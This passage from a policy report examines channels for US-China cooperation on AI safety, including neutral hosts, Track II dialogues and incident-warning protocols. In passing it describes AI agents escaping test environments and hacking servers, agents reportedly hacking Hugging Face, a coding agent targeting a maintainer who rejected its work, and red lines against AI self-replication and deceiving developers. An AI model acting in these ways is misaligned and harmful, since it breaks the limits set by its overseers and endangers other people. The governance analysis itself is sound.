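The network is the most technical of these bodies, and China is not a member. The United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations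 driven forward*.

Dropping "safety" from the network's name suited the Trump administration and may have helped to keep the United States in the network. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the purposes of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". Those aims make an invitation to China unlikely.

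Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide for outside testers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the guide includes advice on how to bring out a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues considered this kind of evaluation work harder to share with a rival. But the network published the guide, so a laboratory in Shanghai can use the same methods without joining. If laboratories in both countries used them, their test results would be easier to compare, even while official talks were frozen.

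If the United States left, the network would lose the government closest to most of the leading developers. The other members could continue under British coordination, but with less access to the most important models.

| Body | United States | China | If the United States left | If China left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | UN member; voted against the panel's appointments but attended the dialogue | UN member; wants a focus on developing countries | Both could continue, with less money and influence | Both could continue, with less money and influence |
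| WAICO | Did not sign | Founder and host | Not a member | Probable collapse |
| Network of AI institutes | Founder and member | Not a member | Could continue under Britain, with poorer access to models | Not a member |

Only the UN bodies include both rivals, and the United States voted against the one that does most of the scientific work.

### What a neutral host supplies

The legal basis of hosting is a headquarters agreement, a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it has its seat. It usually bars the host's police from entering the premises without permission and protects the archives from seizure. Staff receive immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their official work. The host also promises to admit delegates, including those sent by governments it opposes.

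A host state can easily break its promise to admit delegates when it is a party to the dispute. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The UN's legal counsel considered the refusal a breach of the 1947 headquarters agreement but could not force the United States to issue the visa. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, where Arafat spoke in December. A joint AI testing centre in California or Shanghai would face the same difficulty each time a delegate needed a visa.

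Hosts can also arrange meetings that both governments can deny. American and Iranian officials held secret talks in Oman in 2012 and 2013 that helped prepare the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. Officials who want to discuss a serious AI accident may also need to meet secretly, since a public meeting would reveal that something had gone wrong.

Switzerland specialises in hosting international bodies and meetings. A federal law in force since 2008 lets its government grant privileges and immunities to international bodies, so a new one doesn't need a special act of parliament. Switzerland also offered to pay the extra costs of holding a UN trade conference in Geneva in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Geneva will host the next global AI summit in 2027, according to Khaleej Times'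 *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

American and Chinese officials already know Geneva from their 2024 AI talks, and Bessent and He Lifeng met there a year later to negotiate over tariffs. Switzerland has also carried messages between governments that have no embassies in each other's capitals, and has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate. Switzerland could pass on a warning about an AI accident in the same way if the direct US-China line failed, though the Swiss would then learn of the accident too.

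Singapore has gone further than Switzerland on technical AI safety. In April 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on the most important problems in AI safety research, and it did so again in May 2026. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which came out of the second meeting, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes took part, as did researchers from a Chinese state institute, but no US government body is on the list of contributors.

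The secretariat had a similar balance. Singapore's digital regulator shared the work with Beijing-based Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The contributors' priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear "red lines" for loss of control, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

This kind of agreement is easy to reach, because nobody has promised to do the research or hand over the results. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. The agreement still shows that employees of rival companies will sit in the same working groups when a third country invites them. Singapore could turn the conferences into something more permanent. It already hosts the secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum, whose members include the United States, China and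 Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei).

### How hosting has worked under strain

Basing an organization in a neutral country offers limited protection if its participants are still subject to their own governments. RISC-V is a free, open design for the basic instructions that a computer processor carries out. The foundation that manages it moved its legal seat from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 because members outside the United States worried that American trade restrictions could cut them off. Its members include American and Chinese companies. In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with China. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

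Basing the organisation in Switzerland could not have protected an American engineer from such a restriction, because US export law applies to Americans and American technology wherever they are. But the move did make it harder for the US government to close the organisation. Members elsewhere could have continued without the Americans, much as the rest of a multilateral body can after one state leaves.

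CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, shows that an institution in a neutral country need not be neutral. Its scientists worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and later decided to let its cooperation agreement expire. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, affecting about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. Russia had no vote on the decision because it had never been a member state, and Switzerland was one of more than 20 states that could vote.

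CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, because the institute is an international organisation with several member states. Ukraine objected because Russia hosts the institute and provides most of its money. The institute's legal status thus preserved some contact that CERN's agreement with Russia could not. Chinese and American designers of an AI safety body would want an equal vote on suspension, or at least a list of activities that a majority could not suspend.

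Americans and Soviets continued to work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), outside Vienna, after the US government stopped funding it. Scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the US National Academy of Sciences and its Soviet counterpart, founded the institute in 1972 to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. Austria provided a former imperial palace at a token rent. The Reagan administration ended US government funding in 1982, when relations with Moscow were at a low point, and the National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the seat and raised private money.

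That replacement was possible because the members were learned societies, not governments, and because the US government stopped paying without forbidding Americans to attend. IIASA's models of energy demand had fairly little military value. The US government might be less permissive about a joint institute for testing the most capable AI systems.

The 2022-23 Black Sea grain deal was a harder test, because the two main parties were fighting each other. Russia's invasion had stopped Ukraine's grain exports by sea. On 22 July 2022, in Istanbul, Russia and Ukraine agreed to let ships through, signing separate copies of the agreement with Turkey and the UN. Inspectors from all four parties then checked ships together on their way in and out, working from a centre in Istanbul.

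Russia suspended its participation in the Black Sea grain deal on 29 October 2022, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol. The UN, Turkey and Ukraine kept ships moving anyway, and Russia returned four days later after talks with Turkey. By July 2023, when Russia refused another renewal, ships had carried almost 33 million tonnes of food under the deal. Russia complained that Western sanctions still hampered its own exports of food and fertiliser, which the UN had promised to help in a parallel agreement. The deal ended partly because Russia had linked it to those exports, and its short renewal periods gave Russia regular opportunities to leave.

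Turkey was not strictly neutral, but it was a useful host because both Russia and Ukraine needed something from it. It belongs to NATO and had sold Ukraine armed drones, but it refused to join Western sanctions on Russia, and it controls the straits through which the ships had to pass. A host for AI safety cooperation would have less leverage, because no third country controls internet traffic between the United States and China.

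The grain inspectors also had an easier task than AI inspectors would, because they could search a ship's hold for weapons without learning valuable technical secrets. The signing procedure would be easier to apply to AI. Washington and Beijing could each sign a notification agreement with Singapore or Switzerland if a crisis made a joint signature impossible.

### Blocs, vetoes and pressure on hosts

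A common objection to multilateral bodies is that they reproduce the rivalry they are supposed to contain. WAICO and the institutes' network already do this, and the UN can too. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and European countries objected. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, but the vote still divided members over a body they had approved by consensus in August 2025.

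Bloc voting would do less harm to a body that only publishes science or passes messages, because its members would have few decisions to fight over. This is a reason to give a safety secretariat a narrow, technical task and leave resolutions about development or sovereignty to other forums.

Requiring consensus would prevent one bloc from outvoting the other, but it would also let a single state stop the work. In 2014, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent civilian monitors to watch the conflict in eastern Ukraine. Russia blocked the renewal of their mandate in March 2022, a month after its full-scale invasion, so the mission closed when its reports would have been most valuable. The Arctic Council, another consensus body, also halted its work that month. In the UN Security Council, the United States and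 China could each veto any binding decision on AI.

Majority voting has the opposite weakness. It allowed the General Assembly to appoint its AI panel over American opposition, but a General Assembly vote cannot make an American laboratory open its models to inspectors. A designer could use different rules for routine matters and new duties. Routine matters, such as staffing, meeting dates and the next year's basic budget, would continue automatically unless most members voted to stop them. New duties would need the consent of both rivals. Either rival could then block new duties but could not close the office by refusing to renew it.

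Host states also face pressure, and a legal claim to neutrality is little help if one of the parties rejects it. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. Swiss officials said this was compatible with neutrality, which in law mainly forbids military support for a belligerent. In August 2022, Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, but Russia refused, saying that the Swiss were no longer neutral.

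States also have an older reason to be suspicious of a Swiss host. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, and rigged the machines so they could read the messages. Many customers had trusted the firm partly because it was Swiss. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993. Chinese and American engineers would both have good grounds for inspecting every piece of equipment in a Geneva testing centre themselves.

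Singapore has felt pressure from both China and the United States. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and held them for two months. Beijing used the seizure to object to Singapore's military ties with the island. The American chip rule of November 2026 might require a testing centre in Singapore to get Washington's permission for its own computers.

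A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would make it much harder for Singapore to be a neutral host, because Singapore lets American warships and aircraft use its bases under an agreement extended to 2035. It would have to withdraw that access or ask Chinese delegates to meet in a country that was helping their enemy. Switzerland has no comparable agreement and is much farther from the likely fighting. Singapore is well placed to bring AI researchers together in peacetime, but a duty office that both sides might need in a war would be safer in Geneva.

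## Many overlapping channels and direct contact between scientists

Even an office in Geneva could close if one side stopped trusting the Swiss or most of the office's members voted to expel a rival. Governments and scientists can keep several channels going at once, with different sponsors, funders, subjects and meeting places, so that a rupture is less likely to close them all. American and Chinese AI specialists already have something like this, and their meetings continued through more than two years when the two governments held no official talks on AI.

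### The case for many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems, which have several independent centres of activity and no single body in charge. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while larger units did better at specialised work such as analysing evidence in laboratories. In *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010), she applied the idea to climate policy. She argued that people need not wait for a global treaty, because many smaller efforts let them experiment, learn from each other and build trust.

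Her police research suggests that the best number of centres depends on the task. Dozens of groups can usefully do AI safety research, but a warning of an accident should go to an office that everyone knows. The police departments she studied also worked under shared courts and state laws that could settle their disputes, whereas no court can settle disputes between the United States and China.

A regime complex is a loosely linked set of agreements and bodies that handle parts of the same problem. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a regime complex can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty, since states can revise one part without reopening the rest.

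Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same choice for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body would have more political weight and spare governments from having to attend many meetings, but could also be slow and brittle. They thought a well-designed central body could be better than a scattered set of institutions, but a badly designed one that nobody could replace might be worse.

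These authors were mainly interested in how well institutions adapt and perform. The argument that overlap helps systems survive comes from engineering, and Martin Landau brought it into the study of government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Reformers regarded overlapping agencies as wasteful. Landau replied that overlap can make a government more reliable, because the public loses a service only if every agency that provides it fails. This benefit depends on the agencies failing independently.

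### Four channels and one ban

Suppose four channels connect American and Chinese specialists, and each has a 50% chance of closing in any rupture. If they fail independently, the chance that all four close is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one stays open.

Now suppose that in 40% of ruptures a government forbids all contact with the other country. The order closes all four channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each channel still closes in half of all ruptures, but 40 of those 50 percentage points come from the order and 10 from problems specific to that channel. In the 60% of ruptures without an order, each channel therefore closes one time in six, and all four almost never close together. The chance that at least one stays open falls to about 60%.

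More channels of the same kind cannot raise that figure above 60%, but a channel that the order cannot close raises it a good deal, even if that channel closes half the time for other reasons.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one channel stays open |
|---|---|
| One channel | 50% |
| Four channels that fail independently | 94% |
| Two channels, both within reach of the order | 58% |
| Four channels, all within reach of the order | 60% |
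| Two channels, one of them beyond its reach | 75% |
| Four channels, one of them beyond its reach | 80% |

Two channels with different weaknesses are more reliable than many channels that share the same weakness. In the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the tsunami left only one of the plant's more than a dozen emergency diesel generators working. That one was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it kept supplying power to two of the six reactors.

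The percentages for AI channels are invented, since nobody knows how often a government would ban all contact. It is also hard to find a channel that such a ban could not close. The best candidates need no direct contact between Americans and Chinese. Both sides can read published research, for example, and a scientist in Singapore or Canada can talk to each side separately.

An open channel is also useful only if it suits the task. A dialogue that meets twice a year can keep researchers informed, but it cannot replace a duty officer who has to pass on a warning within the hour. Designers therefore have to count the spare channels for each task separately. The United States and China have several channels for exchanging research, but far fewer for urgent warnings.

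### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The most established AI channel began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. It covers AI in national security. The Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia, both private, have funded it, and the teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

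The dialogue grew from more than 20 participants in its fifth round, in October 2021, to more than 40 in its fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Five of the fourteen rounds took place between the official talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026.

Its main public product is a pair of glossaries. Each team wrote its own definitions rather than trying to agree on shared ones, so that readers could see where the two countries mean different things by the same word. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August of that year. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

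The entries for "loss of control" show why this is useful. The American team defined it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI and gave two general meanings: a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

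If an AI agent broke its rules but its operators could still watch it and switch it off, it would be out of control in the first of the Chinese senses but arguably not in the American one. An official in Beijing might therefore expect a warning through the incident channel when an official in Washington saw no reason to send one. The Munich round in February 2026 discussed this term.

It is harder to show that the dialogue changed policy. By April 2024 both teams agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November. But this had been US policy since 2022. Only China's public agreement was new, and it is unclear how much the dialogue contributed to that.

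In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant in the dialogue, said that it rests on mutual interest, not trust. Ryan Hass, another American participant, said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others moved things forward sharply.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety and Concordia AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists rather than security specialists. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the series. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists (Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

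| Meeting | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive their developers |
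| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the first meeting and 32 for the fourth. Signatories have included executives of Chinese AI companies, a researcher from Anthropic and staff of a Chinese state institute. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials.

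The red lines are the most specific of these proposals. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these abilities. The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and keep unsafe ones off world markets. No government has accepted the list as binding. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, no body had the authority to decide whether they had crossed a line.

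Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing that helped run the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, also connects the two research communities. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The organization has written reports with Oxford researchers and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and has run the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference.

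Concordia's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lets foreigners who cannot read Chinese follow Chinese debates. Around the Beijing summit of May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue, it collected the views of Chinese specialists (aisafetychina, in *China US launch AI dialogue*). Such work can continue when nobody can travel, although Chinese authorities could still stop Concordia, a Beijing company, from publishing it.

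### What the channels have in common

These channels have different names and subjects, but they depend on many of the same people and organisations.

| Shared dependency | Channels affected | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The Brookings dialogue, a parallel China-Europe dialogue and IDAIS, two of whose founders work there | An instruction from Beijing to the university |
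| The Berggruen Institute | The Brookings dialogue, which it helped to fund, and the IDAIS meeting in Venice, which it hosted | A change of priorities, or legal limits on its support |
| A small group of scientists | IDAIS, the Singapore meetings and the International AI Safety Report | Retirement, travel bans or political trouble at home |
| Permission to leave China | Every meeting abroad with participants from China | Tighter exit rules |
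| Americans' freedom to meet Chinese institutions | Every channel with American participants | A US ban on contact |

The channels share many of the same people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, lists all four founders of IDAIS among its contributors. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS when it hosted the fifth Brookings round, signed three IDAIS statements. Six people signed all of the first four statements, and Yao was the only one of them based in China. IDAIS could not easily replace him if he could no longer take part.

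The China-Europe dialogue adds only partial protection. It has a separate European partner, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, but *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) lists CISS as the Chinese host of all four meetings in 2024 and 2025. The dialogue would protect against a ban in Washington, since Europeans could still attend, but not against an order from Beijing telling CISS to stop.

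Other meetings have different sponsors and wider agendas. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, discussed AI alongside chips and mobile networks in a dialogue on the digital economy, according to its *Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026, the Asia Society joined a "Track 1.5" meeting of officials and non-officials in Beijing (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)). Such meetings might continue if governments restricted AI research specifically, but a general ban on contact would end them.

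### Why the meetings continued

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li tried to explain why research contact outlived official talks. The Brookings dialogue had survived a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Li noted that such work needs no diplomatic agreement or government budget. US-China climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidential support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

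Li also pointed to the nature of the field. The risks are shared, so each country can use the findings at home even if the two never coordinate their rules. No mature international body assessed AI risks, so researchers did work that governments had already organised in other fields. Former colleagues, many from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, now work across think tanks, companies and government institutes. Li argued that if one channel closed, they could continue through others.

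Shared risk alone cannot explain the difference, because climate change is also a shared risk. The lack of an international assessment body is a weaker reason now that the UN has its AI panel. Personal networks can help people find another channel when a meeting loses its sponsor, but they also lead the same people to take part in several channels, so a few travel bans could damage several at once.

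Private money is the most convincing part of Li's explanation. It allowed Americans to stay at IIASA, near Vienna, after their government stopped paying in 1982, though it could not have protected them from a ban on attending. In July 2020, Trump ordered an end to the US government-funded Fulbright exchange programme with China and Hong Kong to punish Beijing for its Hong Kong security law, but the privately funded Brookings dialogue continued.

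The freeze in official talks was a fairly mild test of the research channels. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva talks of 2024 did not survive the change of US administration primarily because general diplomats and White House staff ran them without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. If that is right, the talks lapsed because they lacked an institutional home. Neither government appears to have tried to close the research channels. They have survived frozen talks and sanctions on particular companies, but none has been tested by a war between the United States and China, even a limited one.

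### Reaching policymakers

American participants in these dialogues have limited influence at home. Li observed that the people who attend them and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly work in separate professional circles, with different funders. No procedure exists for submitting the glossary's definitions to NIST, the US standards agency. Brookings and Tsinghua had held nine rounds of their dialogue before officials met in Geneva, but that experience did not prevent a poor start there. Hass, who called the meeting "shambolic", said that officials arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

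Li proposed appointing people to carry findings from the dialogues to standards bodies, recruiting participants into government, and treating the talks as a source of intelligence about the other side. Recruitment has a precedent in Britain, where Jade Leung moved from the Oxford centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the government's AI institute. Treating the dialogues as a source of intelligence is riskier. It might win over a sceptical congressman, but it would give China's security officials a good reason to stop Chinese scholars from attending.

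Chinese participants have the opposite difficulty, because many work close to the government. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, a coalition launched in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties. Two staff members from one of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, were also among the signatories in Shanghai. Foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether such people are giving their own views. Their position helps them take ideas to officials, but it also means that a government order to stop would reach them quickly.

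Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues, with a key role for US national laboratories such as Sandia. This would probably improve the technical discussion and connect it better to Washington. It would also make the American side more like the Chinese side, because the US government funds those laboratories and could stop their staff from attending.

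### Travel

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to meet. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked the visas of more than 1,000 Chinese students and researchers under an order Trump issued that May. Policy scholars, who more typically take part in Track II, had visa trouble earlier. The *New York Times* reported in April 2019 that, by Chinese academics' estimate, US authorities had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese academics and policy experts in the previous year.

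Westerners have had reason to avoid China too. In December 2018 Chinese authorities detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, and held him for nearly three years. He met Chinese scholars and officials for his work, much as Track II participants do.

Meeting in a third country avoids both problems. IDAIS has met in Britain and Italy as well as China, but never in the United States. But a neutral venue does not help researchers whose own government or employer will not let them leave. The technology outlet *The Information* reported in March 2025 that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports. If such controls spread, foreign scientists would lose direct contact with the people who best understand China's most capable models.

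Participants can replace some travel with video calls, as Brookings and Tsinghua did during the pandemic (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021)). Video works well enough for comparing definitions, but it is probably worse for admitting a mistake or testing an idea that a government might reject, because people speak less freely when they suspect someone is recording.

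### Duplicated effort and convenient venues

Keeping spare channels means paying several groups to do similar work. The burden is greater when those groups need the same few specialists. The Asia Society described the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the US government's largest source of expertise in testing advanced models. If its staff attended every dialogue, they would have less time to test models.

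When there are many forums, a government can also choose the one that requires least of it, a practice known as forum shopping. A government that does not want to discuss the safety of its own models can attend a meeting about development instead. Before the UN dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A conference run by scientists would probably have had a different agenda from one run by ministries.

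Duplication is easier to justify among small unofficial dialogues than among large official bodies. A dialogue of 40 people costs little and requires no government to take a public position, so funders could afford a second one with a different Chinese university and donor, and younger scientists. Peking University is one possible host. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania co-organised a workshop there in May 2025 with scholars from both countries, and found them keen to discuss new approaches to governing AI (Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*).

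## Emergency protocols agreed in advance

The research dialogues cannot carry urgent warnings, so governments need an emergency protocol, agreed in calm times. It should set out who calls whom, about what, how fast and with what proof, so that officials have nothing to negotiate during an accident. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing took five days to turn an American proposal for AI incident warnings into one published sentence, even though they were on good terms. An AI agent loose on the internet could reach a second country much sooner.

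### The parts of a protocol

Suppose engineers at an AI company in California discover one night that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has left its test environment and is breaking into servers in several countries, including China. A protocol would have settled eight things beforehand.

1. Trigger. The two governments list the events that oblige them to send a warning. If the list only covers "serious incidents", the duty officer has to consult lawyers first. An engineer can answer a narrower question at once, such as whether the agent is running on computers that its developer does not control.
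2. Contact point. Each side names an office with staff on duty day and night, who understand the technology and can wake a minister. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no such match. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society doubted that even the American side had enough technical capacity, and noted that the State Department post that helped to lead the talks did not survive the change of administration. A desk in a permanent technical agency would probably last longer.
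3. Message format. Both sides use the same short form, in both languages. It covers what the system is doing, where, since when, whether the developer can stop it, and what the recipient should do. Fixed fields save translation time and keep frightened officials from writing too much.
4. Authentication. The recipient has to know that the message really came from the other government. A familiar voice is no longer enough, because software can imitate one. Officials can exchange cryptographic keys in person beforehand and use them to sign messages. A signature shows who sent the message but not whether it is true, so the sender should add something the recipient can check, such as the network addresses the agent is using.
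5. Deadline. The clock should start when the company discovers the problem. If it started when the government found out, officials could gain time by not asking. The first message can be brief and partly wrong, as long as a fuller one follows.
6. Expected reply. The recipient confirms receipt within minutes and later reports what it has found. Without an agreed reply, the sender could not tell an empty office from a deliberate refusal, such as that of the Chinese defence minister who declined an American call after the balloon incident of February 2023.
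7. Protection against misuse. The recipient promises to use the information only to contain the accident, and not to exploit the weakness or penalise the company. Both sides also agree that a warning does not admit legal responsibility.
8. Drills. Duty officers exchange test messages on a schedule and practise with invented accidents. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China recommended "joint or parallel" exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government could work through the same scenario at home and compare results afterwards, without showing the other how its own chain of command works.

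Drills are easy to neglect because they produce nothing to announce at a summit. But they test whether the other seven parts work, and they make a call from the rival's duty officer routine. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking" before an emergency.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

The American commitment is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which states that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. 虎嗅网 noted that the channel is seventh in the Chinese text's list of eight points, which also covers trade, drugs and pandas.

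Beijing was slow to confirm the emergency line. Bessent proposed it on 20 September, and by the next day China had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 24 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether China had agreed to the line, as Bessent had said. Guo suggested asking the responsible departments, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026). Two days later the Chinese government published its agreement, but 虎嗅网 still found that no Chinese agency had clearly taken charge of the line, which needs one before it can operate.

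Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews.com, he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported his view that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. His wording allows warnings without requiring them, and does not cover cases where American engineers notice a Chinese model misbehaving before its developer does.

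These public statements give no trigger more specific than "serious" and no deadline more specific than "prompt". EconoTimes found that they do not name the staff or explain what should follow an alert. The governments may be keeping some details private, and they would be right not to publish keys or telephone numbers. But a secret trigger would be useless, because companies will usually notice an accident first and need to know what to report.

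The trigger is also what the two sides are most likely to disagree about. The American proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to 虎嗅网, the unresolved issue is who decides whether a threat is serious enough, since China does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Phoenix TV that scholars had already discussed notification in unofficial talks. He thought it was technically feasible if the governments first defined its scope and contacts.

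By late November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, had proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules might prevent some accidents, but duty officers would still need instructions for handling the others.

### Which events deserve a warning

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules in health, finance and other fields. An assessor applies them in order.

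1. Did AI help to cause the event? If not, discard it.
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as they often exclude military uses? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave the developer's computers without permission? Did the developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for escalation at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
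4. Does the event share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases.

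| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
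| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of wider risk without severe harm |
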